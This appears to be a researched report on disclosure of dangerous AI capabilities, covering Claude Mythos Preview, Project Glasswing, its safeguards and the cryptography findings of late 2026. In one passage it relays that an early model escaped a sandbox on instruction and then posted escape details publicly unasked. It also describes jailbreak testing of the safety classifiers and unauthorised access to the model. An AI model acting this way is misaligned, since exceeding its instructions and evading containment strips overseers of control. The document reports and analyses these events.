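A disclosure procedure has to specify what triggers it, who judges how serious the capability is, who is told about it first, how long everyone else waits, what ends the wait early and who can overrule the developer. The documents differ most on the questions in this table.

| Procedure | What starts it | Who hears first | When the public hears |
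|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing house | Evidence of a dangerous capability | The American government | No date |
| Kolt and colleagues | Undecided | Government, participating developers and independent experts | No date |
| Frontier Model Forum | A biological safety test | Depends on the detail | No date for findings; perhaps 12 months for weaknesses |
| Anthropic | A regular report, or a new risk from an internal model | The company's leaders, then its board and trust | Every three to six months, or within 30 days for some internal models |
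| OpenAI | A major deployment | The company's leaders | At launch |

Using a test result to trigger disclosure covers unreleased models, but the developer still has to decide which results are serious enough. OpenAI acted on Astra when it could no longer rule the capability out. This gives defenders more time than waiting for proof, but it causes more false alarms, and people may start to ignore public warnings if many turn out to be wrong. Several experts told the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that capabilities can also grow in small steps, each too small to prompt a report. A rule could address this by comparing each model with the last one reported, as Anthropic's does, rather than with the previous version.

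**Who judges severity.** A developer may play down a result that would delay a launch, or play up one that would bring publicity. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most advanced, has an outside organisation help decide which dangerous capabilities the tests have ruled out. Outsiders still need a common scale. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns that two people could both rate a capability "high" when one means about ten deaths and the other a thousand. It suggests categories like those CISA uses for software flaws, which range from "track" to "act".

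Most of the proposals would have developers tell governments first or among the first, because governments can check a result and coordinate repairs. But a government that learns of a new way to break into computers may want to use it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends that the United States credibly signal to other countries that it will not turn a reported capability into a weapon. Other governments might find that hard to believe, particularly if they learn of the capability months after the United States does.

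Without a deadline for warning the public, the people who already know about a capability decide how long everyone else waits, and they are seldom the people in most danger. Software vendors left flaws unfixed for years when they had no deadline. Project Zero's 90 days would be too short for some capabilities, because defenders would need much longer to prepare. A default date that an outside panel could extend might work better. Suppose a developer finds a capability on 1 March. It would tell the government by 4 March and publish a warning without the method by 30 May, unless the panel granted another 30 days. In the infusion pump example, most makers would not have shipped fixes until September, so the developer would need repeated extensions and would have to show the panel how far the repairs had got each time. Announcing an extension would reveal that a secret existed, so the panel might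 publish only the number it granted each year.

Under the clearing-house proposal, secrecy protects people until attackers both know of the capability and can get a model that has it. After that, secrecy offers little protection. A developer should immediately review whether to end the wait early if there is an attack, a leak or a rival's announcement, though it may still have good reason to withhold the method. None of the documents in the table sets out such a review.

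None of these procedures lets an outsider publish a capability against the developer's wishes. Academics and employees could take their evidence to the clearing house, and Anthropic's outside reviewers can publicly object to redactions, but the company still decides whether to publish. Outsiders can more easily delay disclosure. Anthropic's grounds for redaction include national security restrictions, so a government with the legal power to restrict publication could keep a capability secret after the company was ready to announce it.

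### What is in force in late 2026

The company frameworks are in force, and Britain's AISI and the American CAISI provide some of the testing capacity that the clearing house would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks have also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, which make some voluntary practices mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. This agreement is similar to the exchange between developers that Kolt and colleagues proposed, but it lacks the independent experts and the deposits.

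The clearing house is still only a proposal. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had hoped that Congress would strengthen the reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress does not appear to have created a coordinator since. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers are not binding, and the Forum calls them preliminary. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a written deadline for telling the public that an unreleased model has become dangerously good at hacking.

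## What happened when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it would not offer the model to the public. Instead it gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic withheld the model by choice. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, notes that the company's written policy did not require it to do so.

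### The leak and the announcement

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version widely since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. The public first heard of it on 26 March, when Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft blog post about Claude Mythos. Anthropic blamed human error in its publishing software, closed the store to the public and confirmed that it was testing the model.

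In the leaked draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in hacking skill, predicted that later models would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond, and set out a plan to give defenders a head start. Rivals therefore learned 12 days early that the model existed and what Anthropic thought of it, but the leak contained no proof of its abilities. The leak probably did defenders little harm, since many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April.

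Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days. It had been discussing the model's hacking skill with American officials.

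The public received existence information, demonstrations and test scores on the same day, while only the partners received access. Anthropic held back the details of nearly every flaw because more than 99 per cent of them had no patch yet. For some of these it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that the two match. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A hash lets a developer prove that it had a result on a certain date without revealing the result. Anthropic could have used a hash in October to date its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

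The system card was 244 pages long and, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling to the public. Anthropic wanted to document the model while it developed safeguards for later ones. The card included some unflattering details. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites without being asked.

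### How strong was the evidence of danger?

One of Anthropic's tests was CyberGym, which measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software from descriptions of them. With one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview scored 83 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. The improvement is solid, but it is not much of a reason to withhold a model from the public.

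The Firefox test gave a much better reason to withhold the model. Anthropic took crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, since fixed by Mozilla, and sorted them into 50 groups. Mythos Preview got five attempts per group, 250 in all, to turn a crash into an attack that ran arbitrary code. Carlini and colleagues report 181 working attacks and partial control in 29 more attempts. Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

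Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successes against Firefox used the same two flaws, which the model repeatedly chose as the most promising. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and reran the test, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The test used only the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, without the barriers that normally contain an attack, so a success would not by itself have given an attacker control of somebody's computer.

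Previously unknown flaws were stronger evidence in one respect, because the model could not have memorised them. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, during a search that cost less than $20,000. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times, though Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to produce a working attack overnight and had one by morning.

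Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws was harder to check, because it rested on the model's own ratings. Expert contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. By 22 May, a larger check had covered 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent deserved one of those ratings.

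Outsiders tested the model too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It finished "The Last Ones", the simulated break-in to a corporate network, in three of ten attempts, and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a foothold, but could not say how the model would perform against strong defences. Another outside tester, cited in the system card, found that the model could not discover a new way out of a sealed computer that was properly configured and up to date.

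In June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. The estimate drew on some 15 benchmarks. Some sceptics had said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good. Epoch AI attributed this claim partly to comparisons that used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

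The sceptics had a better case on finding flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch AI pointed out that a sudden rise in spending on finding flaws could explain much of the increase.

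Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them. If public models could already find most flaws, organisations outside Glasswing still had much of what they needed, and Anthropic was mostly withholding the ability to develop exploits, which would help attackers. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this ability was one of the main reasons for the restricted release. The restriction still disadvantaged outside defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people hours of checking.

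### Who was left out, and who got in anyway

The first partners were mostly large American technology companies. Starting with them made sense because a repair to Chrome or Windows protects everyone who installs it. But when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented until then. Hospitals and water companies had therefore known about the danger for eight weeks, but few of them could use the model to defend against it.

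Anthropic estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. Even after the expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, expected smaller companies to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks because they would struggle to keep up.

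At least one group of outsiders used the model without permission. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord group got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online address from what it knew of Anthropic's habits, partly from an earlier breach at another firm. It had reportedly not used the model for attacks. According to The Next Web, the members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

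Lindner thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for the claim about China, but his general point is sound, because every partner Anthropic adds for defence brings in more employees and contractors who could let somebody else in.

The break-in also exposed a weakness in the safeguards. Anthropic monitored Glasswing members for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because legitimate defenders needed to make such requests. Anyone who got past the vetting therefore had a model that was less restricted than a public version would have been. The group used it regularly for about two weeks before Bloomberg published its report. However, the group never had the weights, so Anthropic could cut off its access.

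### What Glasswing found and what people repaired

Anthropic published its first results after 45 days. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find in Firefox 148. In June, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that tests of the model had also found flaws in classified American systems.

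Outsiders can't check most of these figures, because companies often fix their own products without saying how they found the flaw. Companies do appear to be fixing a great many flaws. Palo Alto Networks issued more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. In *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, Ullrich (2026) counted 622 flaws in Microsoft's monthly update, plus 427 in the Chromium code that its browser is built on. Nobody has shown how many of these flaws were found with Mythos Preview rather than with other tools.

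Open-source software is easier to track because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and publishes a running count. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from the first version of that count. The November figures come from *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026), a German review of the programme.

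| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes flaws that nobody had repaired. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws reported by May, about 60 per cent of those early reports still had no known patch after more than five months. Some of these reports were duplicates or mistakes that needed no patch, and Anthropic may have missed some patches that maintainers made quietly. Many others had passed the 90 days that software researchers usually allow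 for a patch.

The delays came from the limited time people had to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, write a report, and design and test a patch. Volunteers do much of this work in open-source projects, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

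The harshest review came in November from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes. Anthropic had recorded just 15 of them since early September, while adding nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its records. KIberblick counted 629 fixes because it found that Garrity had used only one status label in Anthropic's records and missed other patches. It also noted that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, but agreed that too much of the burden had fallen on maintainers.

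Garrity also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. He took this as evidence against the claim that the model was dangerous. The low number is just as consistent with the model being dangerous, since a programme that gets flaws repaired before attackers learn of them should produce the same result. The count also doesn't show what attackers would have found if they had had access to the model.

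In October Anthropic opened a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked to receive every finding. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg's curl project, for example, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and the other six were low severity. Anthropic says that 94.2 per cent of its findings are real, but that figure covers only the 6,376 that outside firms had checked, about 17 per cent of the total.

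### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic kept Mythos-level models from the public for nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members as a replacement for Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. This let it sell the model for programming and office work while still restricting access to its hacking abilities.

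Fable 5 works alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. If a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like a distillation attempt, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 answers the hacking requests itself. For selected biologists, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those on hacking. Anthropic stores the traffic of all these users for 30 days to check for misuse.

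In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks when nobody tried to evade them. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would get almost any request past the safeguards, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use one at scale.

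The timing of Anthropic's statements about its safeguards is a little odd. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a model like this. On 2 June it said again that it had yet to develop them. One week later it called Fable 5's safeguards robust enough for general release. Anthropic may simply have been finishing its tests, as it had planned since April to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. But "once safeguards are ready" is a weak condition for ending a delay if the developer alone decides when that is.

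The arrangement has outlasted the first two models, apart from a suspension that the American government ordered in June. In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a programme that security teams can apply to join, which has three levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same split in the latest generation, with Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations and Fable 5.2 for everyone else. But the vetting protects less than it did in April, because since November anyone has been able to download an open-weight model that roughly matches Mythos 5 at hacking.

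### Was the announcement a warning or an advertisement?

Carlini and colleagues argue for telling the public about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic could have given to its partners without an announcement. Like Google's Francis deSouza, they expect AI to favour defenders in the long run but fear the transition, when attackers may gain first. They hoped the evidence would persuade the whole industry, including the many organisations that could not use the model, to prepare.

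The decision to withhold the model had support outside Anthropic. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted it with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 without knowing what harm that model might do. He argued that the harm from Mythos Preview was specific, because anyone with a credit card could have obtained attacks on nearly all the world's software if Anthropic had released it. Lindner was unsure how much of the danger was real and how much was marketing, but he agreed that defenders now had less time.

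Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the launch "fear-based marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing it to threatening to drop a bomb on people and then offering them a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in few hands. Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was "an overhyped marketing campaign", because Anthropic had offered so little evidence for the thousands of flaws it reported.

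Altman's joke gets the money backwards, since the $100 million was free usage that Anthropic gave away. But free usage can also win customers, and once it ran out, Anthropic planned to charge members two and a half times the price it later set for Fable 5. Altman runs a competitor, and in August OpenAI made a similar announcement about its own unreleased model, Astra. These facts make him a weaker critic, but they don't show that he was wrong, since both companies may have been warning people and advertising at once. A better reply is that Epoch AI, AISI and Mozilla all confirmed a large part of what Anthropic had claimed, whether or not the announcement was also advertising.

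The other objection, that Anthropic advertised a goal to rivals and attackers, has received less public discussion. It follows from Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard, in which a prominent warning draws adversaries' attention to the danger it describes. Anthropic also gave rivals a technical hint by saying that the model's hacking skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from training specifically to hack. A rival could conclude that it needed no special project to get the same result.

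Leading developers probably learned little from the announcement, because they were already working on the same thing. In February OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model trained directly to find software flaws. Some attackers were already using AI too, including a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic had earlier caught using Claude to break into about 30 organisations. Criminals who had not yet taken AI seriously were the most likely to have learned something, but nobody has measured how many of them changed their minds.

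Complete silence would not have lasted long. Anthropic had already leaked the news, thousands of people at the partner companies could have talked, and the surge of patches would have made outsiders curious. The realistic alternative was a quieter announcement that described the danger and the programme without the Firefox comparison or the showcase flaws. Attackers would have gained almost nothing from the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, since the software's maintainers had already patched them. Omitting those flaws would have made the launch less useful as marketing, but a hospital's security staff would then have had only Anthropic's word that they needed to act quickly.

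## How were AI-found weaknesses in cryptography disclosed in late 2026?

Between 30 November and 5 December 2026, AI companies revealed two sets of weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic let outside experts check an attack on lattice cryptography and then published it in full. Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that people use today. They reported these to the American government, but by 6 December neither the companies nor the government had told the public which algorithms were affected.

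Cryptography scrambles information so only someone with the right key can read it. It also lets people sign messages and software so others can check where they came from. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids among the things it protects. Its security depends on mathematical problems nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which would calculate with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, could solve some of these problems quickly. Nobody has built one large enough, but NIST has chosen replacement algorithms, called post-quantum standards, that should resist attacks from one. Two of the main ones are ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures.

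### An attack that is faster only on paper

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, whoever creates a key picks a grid point and publishes a spot close to it. An attacker has to find the grid point nearest that spot, which is easy in two dimensions and, as far as anyone knows, hopeless in hundreds. Describing such a grid normally takes many numbers, so to keep keys small, the designers chose structured lattices, in which a pattern repeats and a short list of numbers describes the whole grid. The repetition also gives attackers something to exploit.

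Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a way to exploit the pattern with a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, assessed the attack. Earlier attacks take time that grows exponentially with $n$, the size of each repeating block. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack takes about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps if the number of blocks stays the same. That grows much more slowly, so the new attack must be faster for large enough blocks.

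The table shows how an attack can be better in theory and worse in practice. It uses invented formulas of roughly the right shape, with $2^{n/2}$ steps for the old attack and $n^{20\log_2 n}$ for the new one.

| Block size $n$ | Old attack | New attack | Which is faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{128}$ steps | $2^{1280}$ steps | Old |
| 8,192 | $2^{4096}$ steps | $2^{3380}$ steps | New |
| 65,536 | $2^{32768}$ steps | $2^{5120}$ steps | New |

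With these formulas, the new attack becomes faster than the older ones at a block size of about 6,400. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use blocks of 256, and their more secure versions add more blocks of the same size, so they never get near that threshold. CIRG estimated that breaking even the smallest versions with the new attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, and called the scale "galactic". The older attacks need far fewer operations, but still far more than any computer can perform.

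The attack still changes how much cryptographers trust structured lattices. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will extend it to real keys. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who once worked for OpenAI, asked in 2022 why NIST did not simply accept larger keys and avoid the structure. He writes in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention, not a reason to worry* that three of Anthropic's other papers strengthened confidence in that alternative, a slower kind of lattice cryptography that may be harder to attack.

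### How the embargo failed

Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the American government on 16 November and published the papers late on 30 November. In those two weeks, the reviewers used AI models to make the attack as cheap as they could, then estimated what it would cost. The public got this reassuring estimate on the same day as the alarming result. Without it, many people would have thought the papers showed that AI had broken the encryption of the future.

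The secret did not last the two weeks. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague posts by employees and claims by researchers that they had seen the findings. By 25 November some people believed that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would have been far more serious than the lattice attack. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation of this. On 28 November the *Guardian* reported that AI companies were holding back significant findings in cryptography. CIRG announced its formation the next day. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) noted that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break. CIRG's announcement led to more speculation about why 21 cryptographers had suddenly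 needed such a group.

Aaronson's blog drew much of the attention. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reported on 27 November that he rejected the factoring rumour but thought AI companies might hold undisclosed work affecting current standards. Readers had asked him directly, and he says his only offence was refusing to lie to them. He compared himself to someone who hears meowing from a bag, is almost certain it holds a cat, and can't rule out other people's reports of venomous snakes. Recht's *Cryptopocalypse* (2026) called the rumour-mongering irresponsible. But the people who had agreed to keep silent could hardly correct the rumours, because even a denial would have revealed something about what they knew.

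Shortly before publication, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had received an early briefing, posted a hash of the paper's title online, which would let him prove later that he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to propose plausible titles until one produced the same hash. This was possible because the title was short and used words from a small specialist vocabulary. Nobody could guess the whole text of a longer document, such as the flaw reports whose hashes Anthropic published in April.

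Suppose a title has ten words, with 20 plausible choices for each. That gives about 10 trillion possible titles, and a computer that checks a billion a second could test them all in under three hours. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long string of random characters to the title before computing the hash, and revealing the string later.

Aaronson posted the title on his blog on 30 November, a few hours before Anthropic released the papers. Specialists could tell from it which kind of lattice the attack worked on and roughly how the attack's running time grew. This can't have helped a rival much with only hours left. Two weeks earlier, a competitor could have learned from the same title which problem to give its own models and that the problem had an answer.

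Aaronson thought Anthropic should have published as soon as the rumours started, since the attack posed no imminent threat. His objection is strong because an embargo protects people by keeping an attack from those who would use it, and nobody could use this one. The reviewers had already had nine days by 25 November. Even if their estimate wasn't ready, Anthropic could have announced in a sentence or two that it had a theoretical result about lattices that did not endanger real keys.

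But publishing early would have answered only some of the rumours. Anthropic and OpenAI also had findings about cryptography in current use, and some of the rumours may have come from people who had heard about those findings. Speculation continued after the lattice papers came out, and within two days the American government confirmed that some of it was right.

### Two warnings on the same day

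On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's classified systems, published an advisory telling the operators of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The NSA explained that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that these, alongside existing worries about quantum computers, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

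The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a much calmer joint statement. They wrote that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

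Both notices could be accurate. The NSA was addressing people who must keep secrets from foreign governments for decades, and it grouped the discoveries with quantum computers. A weakness that only a rich state could exploit, and only in several years, would be significant for them without being immediate or widespread. But the notices would also fit a weakness that attackers could already use against a few targets, and a hospital or a bank had no way to tell which kind was meant.

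The timing made this harder, because people read on Monday that the post-quantum standards were weaker than experts had thought, and on Wednesday the NSA told its operators to adopt them faster. The advice made sense because, as CIRG had already explained, a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. Many readers also assumed that the NSA was reacting to the lattice papers, and Otto (2026) made that connection in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Matishak and Martin (2026) were more cautious in *Feds*, noting that the NSA had written of "companies" in the plural and had left the lattice-based standards in its guidance unchanged. Ben-Sasson (2026), a cryptographer writing for general readers in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, took the warning as a reason to prepare for quantum computers.

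Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the clearest confirmation, saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the NSA had briefed the centre, which said that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use and was separate from the lattice work. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat. His statement made it much less likely that the American agencies had exaggerated a minor result, but the public still had to take officials' word for how serious the discovery was.

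### What Anthropic and OpenAI told the public

The companies confirmed on 5 December that the discoveries were theirs. In the joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they wrote that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them promptly to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

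The developers withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and did not name an algorithm. They also tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in current cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
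| Who heard first | Independent cryptographers and the American government, 16 November | The American government, on a date the companies withheld |
| How the public heard | From Anthropic, 30 November | From American agencies, 2 December |
| What the public got | Complete papers and an outside estimate of the attack's cost | Confirmation that weaknesses exist, and assurances about the danger |
| Who can check them | Anyone | People with access to the secret findings |

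The disclosure of the weaknesses in current cryptography therefore consisted mostly of existence information, but it included a few hints. A rival now knows that AI models can find the weaknesses and that two companies have already done so. It also knows to search for flaws in the mathematics rather than mistakes in software, and it can leave out the post-quantum standards. A laboratory that doubted whether such a search would be worth the computing time now has much less reason to doubt it.

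Rivals would probably have learned more from the dates. Anyone who knew when each company found its result could work out which models were available at the time, and so how strong a model the search needed. The companies gave no reason for withholding the dates, but this would be a sensible one.

The word "separately" could mean that both companies found the same weakness or that each found a different one. If they found the same one, other developers with similar models are likely to find it too, much as two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of each other. The companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones, which suggests they don't expect the secret to last.

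### Speculation and falling prices

Outsiders searched the official advice for clues. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that it does not approve for government systems, though some are widely used elsewhere. The agency did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. A respected cryptography engineer nevertheless used the list to infer which algorithm had the problem. Others made their own guesses or passed on what unnamed sources had told them.

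The NSA could hardly have avoided giving such clues, because attackers could use any advice about what to replace first to decide what to examine. The agency could have told operators to replace everything at the same speed, but they would then have spent much of their time on systems that weren't in danger.

Some experts tried to calm people down. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said that people were reading too much into the advisories, which set out a strategic priority and did not signal an emergency. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to switch quickly. But Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, called the matter "a big deal". He confirmed that his company had received a briefing and said that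 he couldn't yet give all the details.

Investors reacted before they knew what the weaknesses were. Bitcoin relies on digital signatures to prove who owns each coin, and the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affected those signatures. According to The Rupture Brief, Bitcoin fell by more than a quarter, from about $59,600 at the close on Tuesday 1 December to $43,200 on Saturday afternoon. The joint statement lifted the price by roughly $1,400 within three minutes, but the gain had disappeared by mid-afternoon. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Some of Bitcoin's fall may have had other causes, though the sudden rise after the statement suggests that traders were watching for news about cryptography.

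Officials also felt they had to reassure people about everyday life. "Bank accounts are not being drained," one told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026), adding that nobody needed to hoard food. The reporters called the previous week's warnings a "chaotic rollout" that the companies and the government hoped not to repeat.

Johnson (2026) called the disclosure process "messy and confusing" in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, published by CyberScoop on 6 December. Johnson attributed much of the speculation to the lack of detail. Even after the joint statement, outsiders did not know whether the weaknesses broke any algorithm completely or only weakened the assumptions behind it. An attack that cuts the work from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{110}$ would be a major mathematical discovery but useless to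 a thief, whereas one that cuts it to $2^{50}$ would let a thief with rented computers read people's messages.

### The race to replace old cryptography

The warnings came during a migration that governments had planned to spread over many years. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 to speed it up. Otto reports that the order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but Matishak and Martin report that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, though they must move their most important systems much sooner. The table follows the more detailed account.

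| Who has to switch | By when |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of new American national security systems | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google, for its own systems | 2029 |
| American agencies, for their most important systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures |
| American agencies, for everything else | 2035 |

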